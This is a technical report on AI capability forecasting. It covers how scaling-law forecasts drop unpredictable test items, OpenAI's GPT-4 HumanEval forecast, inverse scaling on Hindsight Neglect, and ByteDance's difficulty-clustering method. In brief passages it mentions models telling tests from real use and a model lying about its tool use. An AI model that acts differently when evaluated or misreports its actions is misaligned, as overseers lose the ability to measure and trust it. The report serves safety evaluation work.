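# Do AI capability forecasts built on predictable test items miss dangerous jumps?

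## How capability forecasts are made before training

A capability forecast is a developer's estimate, made before training a large AI model, of how well the model will do on a given test. Developers usually train several much smaller models in the same way, measure how their scores change with size, and extend the trend to the size of the planned model, called the target model below.

Developers want these forecasts partly because large training runs are expensive and partly for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that knowing roughly what a model will be able to do leads to better choices about safety and release. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) hope that reliable forecasts would help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire hazardous capabilities, which could enable severe harm through, for example, advanced cyberattacks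 or help with biological weapons. Testing the finished model is not a full substitute for forecasting. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

Capability forecasts have become fairly accurate, but some of that accuracy comes from choosing what to forecast. Many test questions show no usable trend in small models, and several methods leave them out. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 80 questions on a 100-question test that do show a trend, and correctly predicts that the target model will solve 60 of them. That forecast is exactly right whether the model solves none of the other 20 or all of them. If those 20 are the questions that require a working cyberattack, the forecast is of little use to a safety team. This report examines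 whether that happens in practice or is only a logical possibility.

### Items, pass rates and the small-model ladder

A test set is a collection of questions or tasks, called items, that are scored separately. Two common test sets in this field are GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which contains tasks that require writing short Python functions. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. The pass rate is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. For example, a model that solves an item in 30 out of 200 attempts has a measured pass rate of 15% on that item. The test score is the average pass rate over all items.

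Size here usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOPs.

Those are the dimensions of the largest model in Delphi, a family of open models that the Marin team trained to study forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues use Delphi models at twelve compute budgets, the largest about 33,000 times the smallest. A series like this, in which a developer trains smaller models the same way with increasing compute, is called a small-model ladder. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the word "ladder" for the small models they trained to predict how larger ones would do on individual tasks.

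### Why loss is easier to forecast than test scores

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

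Loss falls with compute along a remarkably regular curve, the scaling law

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, a is a positive constant and b is negative. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never wholly predictable. Subtract c, put both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the curve becomes a straight line that the forecaster simply extends. If b were −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would shrink the removable part of the loss by about 11%.

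*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains where this form comes from. Loss falls with the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens d, as ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ. Compute C is proportional to p times d. If the developer splits the compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the loss above ε falls as C^(−ικ/(ι+κ)). For example, if ι and κ were both 0.3, b would be −0.15.

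OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. In the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller Delphi models, the Marin team reports a preregistered forecast that used 300 times less compute than the largest run and came within 0.2% of that run's final loss. Such forecasts require care. When Lourie and colleagues tuned very small models, starting at 4 million parameters, they could not find a reliable law with only 4 or 16 training configurations per size and needed 256 for an accurate one.

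Test scores are much harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, following each item on twelve multiple-choice tests from the model's raw probabilities to the final mark, across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated positively with compute, at above 0.75, for about 90% of items. Comparing the correct answer with the wrong options cut that share to about 40%. Marking each item right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

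Whether a model gets a multiple-choice item right depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that is not on the list. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it now gets the item wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the loss on the correct answer carries no information about them. Loss also averages over a vast number of tokens and gives partial credit on every one, whereas a test may have a few hundred items.

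### Two routes to a score

A forecaster who wants a test score and not a loss can go about it in two ways. The direct route fits a curve from compute straight to the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are positive constants for each test. Take α = 0.2 and a small model that scores 10%. With ten times the compute the formula gives 23%, with a hundred times 40%, and with a thousand times 56%. They fitted it to models of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and forecast models up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the worst, on GSM8K, was 5.6. That is good, though 6.7 times is a short reach next to the factors of 300 or 10,000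 in the loss forecasts.

The other method forecasts scores through loss, using one curve from compute to loss and another, usually S-shaped, from loss to score. Bhagia and colleagues use this method with a separate loss for each task. It is useful because loss changes even where scores do not. In the Delphi models, scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, HumanEval and a trivia test, where scores are near random at small and medium scale but the loss on the correct answer remains informative. However, fitting the second curve requires models whose scores have risen above near-random levels, so the Marin team had to fit it on other developers' models.

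The loss route also has two sources of error because it fits two curves. When Krajewski and colleagues tried both routes on their own models, the direct route was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two versions of the loss route were off by 4.4 and 4.7. However, they fitted the direct formula only to runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so the comparison doesn't show which route is better in general. It provides little evidence about items that small models fail altogether, which are the ones that matter here.

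The link from loss to score can also break when the data change. Models with equal loss tend to have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data are the same. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), across three configurations of a second training stage, lower loss went with worse test scores, possibly because the new training data no longer resembled the tests. The choice of text used to measure loss matters too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models from two training corpora on CoQA, a question-answering test. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which corpus looked better.

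### Why forecasters drop items

Forecasters most often leave out a test item because the smaller models' scores on it give no signal. If those models all score zero, many different curves fit the results equally well. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this kind of forecast with the Qwen2.5 models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A standard curve fitted to the two smallest models, which both scored near zero, put the 32-billion-parameter model close to 100%, but it scored 12%. On GSM8K, a standard curve fitted to the small Delphi models missed the largest model's score of 25.9% by 13 points, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute barely helped. Given results like these, it makes statistical sense to leave such items out.

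Noise is another reason to be selective about test items. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that ARC Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of 1-billion-parameter models, near the end of training. They then used the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tests. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tests where the large model's own score was noisier (a correlation of 0.65). They also found that a subset with fewer than half of a test's items can give better forecasts than the whole test, so a developer who wants a small forecast error would be right to discard many items.

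OpenAI also noted that performance on a single HumanEval problem may occasionally get worse with scale. The formula from Krajewski and colleagues can only produce rising scores, so it cannot fit an item whose scores fall. Forecasters also cannot safely assume that a decline will continue. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

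Some forecasts leave out test items, and others leave out models. OpenAI restricted its forecast of GPT-4's coding score to problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that sorts items by difficulty, extrapolates from a "predictable subset", and maps the result back to the full test. Krajewski and colleagues keep every item but drop the weakest models, which works only if some of the models used for the forecast are large enough to score above the floor.

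A forecaster can keep every item by replacing the score with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, or by sampling each item many more times in the hope of a rare success. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead show small models part of a worked solution, so that they score above zero, and fit a joint curve over model size and amount of help. But the continuous measure is not the score people care about, the extra sampling can take a lot of compute, and the hints usually require a correct worked solution for every item.

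All of these filters select items by score, not content. A forecaster who drops an item because small models never solve it does not need to know whether it is a tricky puzzle, a misprinted question or a step in a cyberattack.

### What "jump" means

People who worry about dropped test items often say that these items may hide a jump. "Jump" has at least three meanings, and a lot of disagreement comes from mixing them up.

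The true success rate can itself jump. Suppose compute increases tenfold three times, and the pass rate on an item goes 1%, 1%, 2%, 60%. The largest model can usually do something that the others almost never could, and changing the scoring would not remove that difference.

A jump can also appear in a thresholded score, which turns a gradual quantity into a yes or no. For example, three models of increasing size might assign probabilities of 30%, 34% and 38% to the correct answer on a multiple-choice item, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 36%. If the item is marked on each model's top choice, the first two models get it wrong and the third gets it right. On a test of 100 such items, the score would jump from 0 to 100% between the second and third models, although the probability of the correct answer rose by only 4 percentage points each time. The jump is partly an artefact of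 marking, but such jumps are not always harmless, because a small improvement can also turn a failed cyberattack into a successful one.

Finally, whether a rise counts as a jump can depend on the forecast. Suppose the pass rate doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The curve has no sudden change, but a forecaster who fits a straight line to the first three values will predict about 8% for the last model and be wrong by 24 points. A forecaster with the right curve, however, could predict even a steep rise.

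Forecast error is probably the biggest concern for a safety team, because it determines whether safeguards are ready in time. Evidence that the model's abilities change suddenly is only indirectly relevant, since sudden change makes forecast errors more likely but they can also occur without it.

### Three claims to test

The worry about dropped items sounds like a single argument, but it rests on three claims that can be true or false independently.

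The test items dropped from a forecast may differ systematically from those kept, which would make the target model's results on the kept items a poor guide to its results on the rest. The statistical theory of missing data gives conditions for when this is the case. Showing that the dropped items are hard for small models is not enough to establish it, because a forecaster may be able to adjust for difficulty.

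Another assumption is that hazardous capabilities are concentrated among the dropped items. This could be false even if the statistical claim holds. Krajewski and colleagues point out that popular tests contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions, and a filter might mostly remove those. Dangerous skills might also improve as smoothly as harmless ones. However, a single dangerous ability among the dropped items would be enough to create a blind spot, even if such abilities weren't concentrated there.

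The remaining claim is that people who use the forecast read it as if it also covered the dropped items. A developer who reports that a forecast leaves out the hardest fifth of a test, and who relies on other evidence for that fifth, has an incomplete forecast but is not misled by it. The danger arises when people deciding whether to train or release a model use the figure for the predictable items without being told that it leaves out the rest.

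## The GPT-4 coding forecast and the problems it left out

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a forecast of the model's coding ability that it had made in advance. OpenAI did this work mainly because it could not do much tuning on a run of that size and needed training methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale. These methods let it extrapolate from small models to GPT-4.

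The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that HumanEval's makers wrote the problems by hand because the models had trained on much of GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many existing problems. Each problem describes a function and comes with an average of 7.7 automatic tests. An attempt succeeds if the code passes all of them.

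The small models behind the forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That is a large extrapolation for a score forecast (Krajewski and colleagues went 6.7 times beyond their largest fitted run). OpenAI says it registered its predictions before training ended and used only information available before training began. This matters because a forecaster who has seen part of the result can pick a curve that fits it. But OpenAI named no public registry, so readers must rely on its account of the timing.

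### The fitted law

OpenAI did not forecast the test score directly. It fitted

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, P is a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. To get the left side, take the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, average over the set, and flip the sign. The result is zero for a model that always solves everything, and it grows as pass rates fall.

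OpenAI's graph shows training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C is 1 for GPT-4 and its forecast value is α. The report doesn't give the constants, but if α were 0.5 and k were 0.2, a model with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have a value of 5, which corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of 0.7%. At a thousandth of the compute, the value would be 2.0 (14%), and for GPT-4 it would be 0.5 (61%). The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever pass rates differ between problems, but sorting problems into groups of similar difficulty, as OpenAI did, should narrow that gap.

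OpenAI presented the law as a pattern it had found in the data. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula, with model size in place of compute, from the scaling law for loss. To write a particular correct program, a model has to produce every token correctly, so its chance of success is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens, and loss falls as a power of scale. If the loss on every token falls at the same rate and scale can remove all of it, the sum also falls as a power of scale.

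The derivation shows how steady progress on tokens can produce a steep rise in pass rates. A model that gives each token of a 100-token program a 95% probability gets the whole program right 0.6% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. But the argument assumes that one way of writing the answer dominates all the others, which is doubtful for code because many different programs can pass the same tests.

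The law also makes the strong assumption that every pass rate in the set approaches 100% as compute grows, because its right side goes to zero. A problem with a misprint that makes it unsolvable can't follow the law, and neither can one on which larger models do worse.

### Why one unsolved problem breaks the average

If a small model has pass rates of 50%, 10% and 2% on three problems, the natural logarithms of those rates are −0.69, −2.30 and −3.91. Their average is −2.30, and the quantity in OpenAI's law is the negative of that average, 2.30.

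Now make the third problem harder:

| Pass rate on the third problem | Ordinary average pass rate | Minus the mean log pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.7% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.3 |
| 0.0001% | 20.0% | 5.6 |
| 0 | 20.0% | infinite |

The ordinary average hardly changes, but the log average keeps growing, and at zero it is infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The results on the other two problems don't change this. Even with 163 solvable problems and one unsolved one, the log average would be infinite, and a forecaster can't fit a curve through an infinite point.

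Replacing the zero with a small number would make the forecast depend mostly on the forecaster's guess. In the table, putting in 0.1% gives 3.3 and putting in 0.0001% gives 5.6. A run of failures also doesn't show that the true pass rate is zero, since a model with a pass rate of 1% has about a 13% chance of failing 200 attempts in a row. OpenAI judged very low pass rates "difficult or impossible to estimate" and left the problems out. Researchers have since developed sampling methods for such low rates.

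So OpenAI had to exclude the problems, but only because it had chosen to average logarithms. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues later used has the same shape but takes the logarithm of the average score, which stays finite as long as the model solves anything. A very hard problem then has almost no influence on the fit, as the middle column shows, so a forecaster who keeps it learns little more about it than one who drops it.

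### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

OpenAI's rule restricted both the problems and the models, because every model in the fit had to solve every problem in the set at least once, given some large number of attempts. If the smallest model can solve only the 60 easiest problems, a forecaster can keep that model and forecast performance on those 60, or drop it and forecast performance on more problems using only the remaining, larger models.

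OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It made predictions for all six buckets but plotted only the third easiest. According to the graph's title, that bucket has 23 problems, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| Part of HumanEval | Problems | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket that OpenAI plotted | 23 | 14% |
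| Other five buckets together | 126 | 77% |
| Hardest problems, with no forecast | 15 | 9% |

The published graph therefore covers about one problem in seven. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five buckets did almost as well, with one exception, but it gave no error figures.

The forecast excluded 15 of the test's 164 problems, which can change the overall score by at most 9 percentage points. GPT-4's published score on the whole test was 67%, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. That score doesn't show how many of the 15 hardest problems GPT-4 solved. It could have solved none of them and about 74% of the rest, or all of them and about 64% of the rest.

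OpenAI was fairly open about this in the technical report. It disclosed the exclusion rule and the number 15, and in the abstract it claimed accurate prediction only for "some aspects" of performance. On the public launch page, OpenAI wrote that it had successfully predicted the pass rate on "a subset" of HumanEval but did not explain how it had chosen the subset, so a reader of that page alone could not have known that the hardest problems were missing.

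### Where the forecast missed

The exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had predicted. This is a little surprising, because small models often solve easy problems, and their pass rates on these problems are the simplest to measure. Having good data on the problems was evidently not enough to forecast performance on them accurately.

OpenAI did not explain why GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest bucket. Part of the cause may be how the problems were sorted. Some probably landed in that bucket because the smaller models happened to be unusually good at them, and GPT-4 may not have been. A sharp drop on even one problem could also have caused the miss, because the log average is very sensitive when pass rates are high. OpenAI had noticed that performance on single problems sometimes gets worse with scale. Suppose the law predicts a 98% pass rate on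 each of 25 easy problems, which gives a value of 0.020. If GPT-4 manages 98% on 24 of them but only 30% on the last, the value is 0.068, more than three times the prediction.

For a safety team, this was the less worrying kind of error, since the model was less capable than forecast. But it provides no reassurance about the hardest problems. Small models already score about zero on those, which leaves little room to do worse, so any surprise would more likely be a model doing better than expected.

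OpenAI hypothesised that its law holds for every problem in HumanEval. This has some support, because the law worked nearly as well in most of the difficulty buckets, with no obvious sign of breaking down as problems got harder. But GPT-4's results on the 15 hardest problems could not test the hypothesis, because OpenAI had no prediction to compare them with.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not yield a forecast for those problems. A small model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute might solve each of two problems about once in 22,000 attempts, with both problems following the law exactly. After a few hundred attempts, both would look impossible. Yet GPT-4 will solve the first 0.7% of the time if its k is 0.1, and the second 73% of the time if its k is 0.5. The small model's failures do not distinguish these cases, and anyone worried about a dangerous capability needs to know which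 one applies.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict and gave Hindsight Neglect as its example. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11.

Each of the task's 315 questions describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The right answer is no, because on average the bet loses $46.70.

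Before the question, the prompt gives the model ten worked examples with correct answers. In all ten, the good bets happened to win and the bad bets happened to lose, so the examples fit equally well with judging a bet by its expected value or by its outcome. Small models learn neither rule and guess, scoring about 50%. Somewhat larger models learn the wrong rule, judging by outcome, and apply it consistently. McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy dropped below chance at around 10^22 FLOPs.

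OpenAI's earlier models followed this decline and GPT-4 reversed it, but comparing them is not a clean test of scale. The models were not a series of increasing sizes trained the same way, and McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the GPT-4 in OpenAI's graph had received further training on human feedback, which might have helped it follow the question.

Better evidence comes from Google's PaLM models, which shared a training protocol. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran four sizes on the same task:

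| PaLM model (parameters) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, with a reasoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 88.3% | 97.1% |

A forecaster who had only the two smallest models' scores would have expected accuracy to keep falling. The third model's score would have shown accuracy recovering to roughly the level of a coin toss, but the three scores together gave no clear sign that it would reach 88%. Wei and colleagues suggest that only large models can ignore the tempting wrong rule and calculate the expected value, though they call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

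The last column shows the results when the researchers added an example with its reasoning written out, so that the models also reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose with each step up in model size, and the 62-billion-parameter model already reached 91%. Much of the apparent suddenness came from how the researchers asked the question. This helps forecasters, who can try several prompts on small models, but it also means that a forecast based on one prompt may badly underestimate what a model can do with another.

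The reversal has lasted. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and most of them were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect.

OpenAI's exclusion rule, which deals with missing data by filtering out unsolved problems, would not have removed a task like this. A model that samples its answers to yes-or-no questions will sometimes get each one right, even if it strongly favors the wrong answer, so every question could pass the filter. Because the fitted law can only rise, it would then have described the decline as a flat line at best.

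### What OpenAI promised next

OpenAI called accurate forecasting important for safety and planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins". This is a stricter standard than it had met with GPT-4, when it registered predictions after training had started but before it finished. On the launch page, OpenAI added that such prediction gets far too little attention for its potential impact and that it was scaling up its own efforts.

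OpenAI does not seem to have published another registered forecast of this kind since, though the long documents that accompany its releases may contain one. The nearest later case is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which includes registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave after release, in 20 categories such as lying about its use of tools. To make them, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, deleted the last reply in each, had the new model write its own, and counted the bad replies. Across this release and several earlier ones, which OpenAI analysed in retrospect, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as 15 or about 7.

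Later data could contradict this forecast, but OpenAI could make it only once the model existed, so it can't help decide whether to train the model. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and relies on targeted testing for those.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released more data from the company's training runs. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports internal loss measurements and proposes loss as a common measure for developers and for shared safety standards. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had already trained these models, and the measurements track loss on the company's own code, not the share of problems a model can solve.

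## A forecast that clusters items by difficulty and filters them

OpenAI made no forecast for the 15 hardest HumanEval problems. ByteDance researchers later developed Clustering-On-Difficulty, a method that also drops items but still produces a forecast for the whole test. They described it in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, released in February 2025 and revised for the ICLR conference in 2026. A forecast for the whole test has to include some score for the dropped items. The method doesn't give that score explicitly, but we can calculate it with simple algebra.

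### From repeated attempts to clusters

ByteDance trained eight small models, from 122 million to 12 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the performance of a ninth with about 70 billion. All nine share an architecture and a mix of training data, and the larger models were trained on more data. Training the ninth model took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOPs. That is 27 times the compute used for the largest small model, a much smaller gap than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast.

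Each small model attempts every item 100 times. Because scores on single items drift during training, the researchers repeat the 100 attempts on the versions of the model saved just before and after the chosen one, then average all three results. The resulting pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, form the item's difficulty vector. If an item's vector is (0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.38, 0.51), the two smallest models never solved it and the largest solved it about half the time.

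The researchers then remove every item that no small model ever solved, because such an item would lower the average of any cluster it joined. They acknowledge that the target model may still solve some of these items, and write that for them "we cannot estimate when emergence will occur".

Some of the zeros may come from the sampling settings. The models choose each token only from the most likely candidates, which together make up 70% of the probability. If every correct solution needs a token outside that group, the model will never produce a correct solution at this setting, however many attempts it gets. Without the cut-off, more attempts might produce a rare success, and they would add little cost. For a test that uses a million tokens per run, the researchers estimate that 100 runs would cost about 0.002% as much as training the 12-billion-parameter model.

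The mean-shift algorithm groups the remaining items by finding crowded regions among the difficulty vectors. It starts from one vector, averages all the vectors within a fixed radius, moves to that average, and repeats until it stops moving. Items that end up at the same place form a cluster. ByteDance's version also removes items that lie farther than the radius from their cluster's centre, dissolves clusters of fewer than 10 items, and runs again on the unclustered items until nothing changes. It then drops any items that still have no cluster as outliers, too.

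The minimum of 10 items per cluster would be a problem for many tests of hazardous capabilities. A test of 40 long hacking tasks could form at most four clusters, and the researchers warn that the method is unstable on small tests.

### The curve and the filter

For each cluster, the researchers fit the curve

y(C) = g + (1 − g) exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where y is the cluster's average pass rate, C is training compute and g is the score from guessing. The constants a and b shape the climb, and c sets a ceiling of g + (1 − g)e^(−c), which the cluster never exceeds however large the model.

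For example, if compute is measured in multiples of the smallest model's, and g = 0, a = 4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the smallest model scores 1.7% on the cluster, the 12-billion-parameter model 41% and the target 60%. With these values, no model could score above 90%, however much compute it used.

OpenAI's law has no ceiling and no guessing term. When ByteDance removed the ceiling from its own curve, which amounts to assuming that every item eventually becomes solvable, the error on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 0.47 to 4.10 points. Removing both the ceiling and the guessing term raised it to 8.85.

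The filter keeps a cluster only if its fitted curve has *a* above 1, *b* above 0.1, and *c* at least 0 but below 1. A small *a* or *b* means that scores hardly rise with compute. A large *c* means a low ceiling on scores, which is 37% at *c* = 1 with no guessing. A cluster of hard items whose scores have only just begun to rise could easily fail this filter, because a few scores near zero barely determine the curve.

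The items in the remaining clusters make up the predictable subset. To forecast the target's score on it, the researchers extend each cluster's curve to the target's compute and average the results, giving larger clusters more weight.

### An error in the published theorem

ByteDance supports the curve with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the average loss on the correct answers falls along a power law, and that a model's chance of giving the right answer to an item with loss L is exp(−L). The average of exp(−L) over many items differs from exp(−μ), where μ is the average loss, so *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* adds a correction of σ²/(2μ), where σ² is the variance of the losses.

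That term is wrong. The standard second-order expansion is

E[exp(−L)] ≈ exp(−μ)(1 + σ²/2)

so the theorem should add exp(−μ)σ²/2. Two pairs of items show the difference, ignoring guessing:

| Losses on the two items | True average pass rate | Standard expansion | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 38.5% |
| 4 and 6 | 1.04% | 1.01% | 10.7% |

The slip is in the proof. The researchers first show, correctly, that the ordinary mean of a set of pass rates exceeds their geometric mean by about the variance divided by twice the mean. They then use the mean and variance of the losses instead of those of the pass rates. One sentence in the 2025 version of *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* correctly refers to the mean and variance of pass rates.

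The error does not change ByteDance's forecasts, because the fitted curve leaves the term out, but it does affect when leaving it out is safe. The researchers say σ²/μ² must be small, but the correct formula requires σ² itself to be small. For example, if the losses in a cluster of hard items are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, σ²/μ² is only 0.04, but the true average pass rate is 7.4 times exp(−10), the estimate without the term.

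Clustering is supposed to prevent this by grouping similar items, but it compares pass rates, and items with similar pass rates near zero can have very different losses. Suppose every small model solves one item 0.1% of the time and another 5% of the time. The items' losses are 6.9 and 3.0, but their pass-rate vectors are only 0.14 apart. The method allows a cluster radius of up to 0.3, so the two items could share a cluster. The theory therefore gives the least support to forecasts for the hardest clusters.

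### How accurate the forecasts were

ByteDance tested the method on eight test sets covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, reading, general knowledge and exam questions. The errors are in percentage points:

| Method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering-On-Difficulty, complete | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Clustering only: forecast each cluster and average, with no mapping | 2.24 | 5.26 |
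| One curve from compute to score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve from compute to pass rate | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| A curve made of several power-law segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Compute to loss, then loss to score | 5.29 | 9.39 |

These are good results. The largest error is especially low, since each rival method missed by at least 6 points on some test. But the researchers tested the design against a target whose scores they already had. Replacing their clustering algorithm with ordinary mean-shift would have raised the mean error to 2.51, and replacing it with K-means would have raised it to 3.06. A developer making a real forecast would not know in advance which algorithm would be most accurate.

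The researchers write that they kept the target's results out of the clustering, but an appendix gives the difficulty vectors nine entries, although there are only eight small models. This is probably a slip. If the ninth entry were the target's pass rate, the clustering would have used part of what the forecast was meant to predict.

ByteDance also applied the clusters from its original models to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, in this case 32 billion, for each token. Over seven test sets, the mean error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, on the coding test MBPP. A single curve from compute to score had a mean error of 3.95 and a largest error of 7.86. The clustering method's lower mean error came entirely from AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. On the other six test sets, the single curve had the lower mean error, 3.3 against 3.5. The researchers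 suspect that an item's difficulty differs somewhat between the two kinds of model.

The other test covered a final stage of training, in which ByteDance trained the 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion more tokens of higher-quality text. The mean error was 2.18 points. The model scored 52.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against a forecast of 56.4%, and 84.1% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, against a forecast of 79.3%. The forecast was too high on four of the eight test sets and too low on the other four, so there is no sign that it routinely underestimates scores.

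### What the method drops, and whether dropping helps

ByteDance reports that the predictable subset contains about 53% of BBH, 77% of MATH and 94% of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

The reasons for dropping items differ between tests. On BBH, about a third of the items fit no cluster, which accounts for most of the 47% left out. The method keeps similar shares of easy and hard BBH items, and the researchers say scores on some questions oscillate and improve little with more compute. On MATH, only 6% of the items are outliers, and many of the dropped items are so hard that even the 12-billion-parameter model scores near zero. MATH is therefore the better test of the worry about hard items, while BBH mainly tests whether the method can cope with noise.

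To find out whether the curve filter helps, the researchers switched off its thresholds. The mean error rose from 1.55 to 2.61 points and the largest from 2.68 to 5.33. More than half of the total increase came from BBH, where the error went from 0.47 to 5.33. But three of the forecasts improved:

| Test set | Error with the filter | Error without its thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.38 |
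| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.39 | 1.10 |

On these tests, the method could have kept more clusters without making the forecast less accurate. For MATH this is mildly reassuring, because a large jump in the rejected clusters should have made the forecast worse when they were included. However, errors in different clusters can cancel out, and removing the thresholds does not restore items that no small model solved.

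Relaxing the threshold on a or b made almost no difference, but tightening the limit on c from 1 to 0.5 raised the mean error to 2.21 and the error on DROP, a reading test, from 1.05 to 3.59. The tighter limit excludes clusters with a ceiling below about 61%.

### The score the method gives to dropped items

The researchers forecast a score on the predictable subset, then convert it into a score for the full test. They plot each small model's score on the full test against its score on the subset and draw a smooth rising curve f through the points. If the forecast for the subset is x, the forecast for the full test is f(x).

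Let π be the share of items in the subset. The full score is a weighted average of the two parts, so if d is the average score on the dropped items,

f(x) = πx + (1 − π)d

and therefore

d = (f(x) − πx)/(1 − π).

Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a missing value with an estimate. The estimate here is implicit, because choosing f amounts to choosing d.

In an invented case that resembles MATH, the subset contains 76.8% of the items. The method forecasts a score of 58% on the subset, and the curve converts this to 48% on the full test. The kept items contribute 0.768 × 0.58, or 44.5 percentage points, of that 48%. The other 3.5 points must come from the 23.2% of items that the method dropped, so it has in effect forecast that the target will solve about 15% of them.

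That figure is sensitive to the curve. If f gave 47% instead of 48%, the figure for the dropped items would be about 11%, and if f gave 49%, it would be about 19%. A small error in f on the full test becomes more than four times as large for the dropped items.

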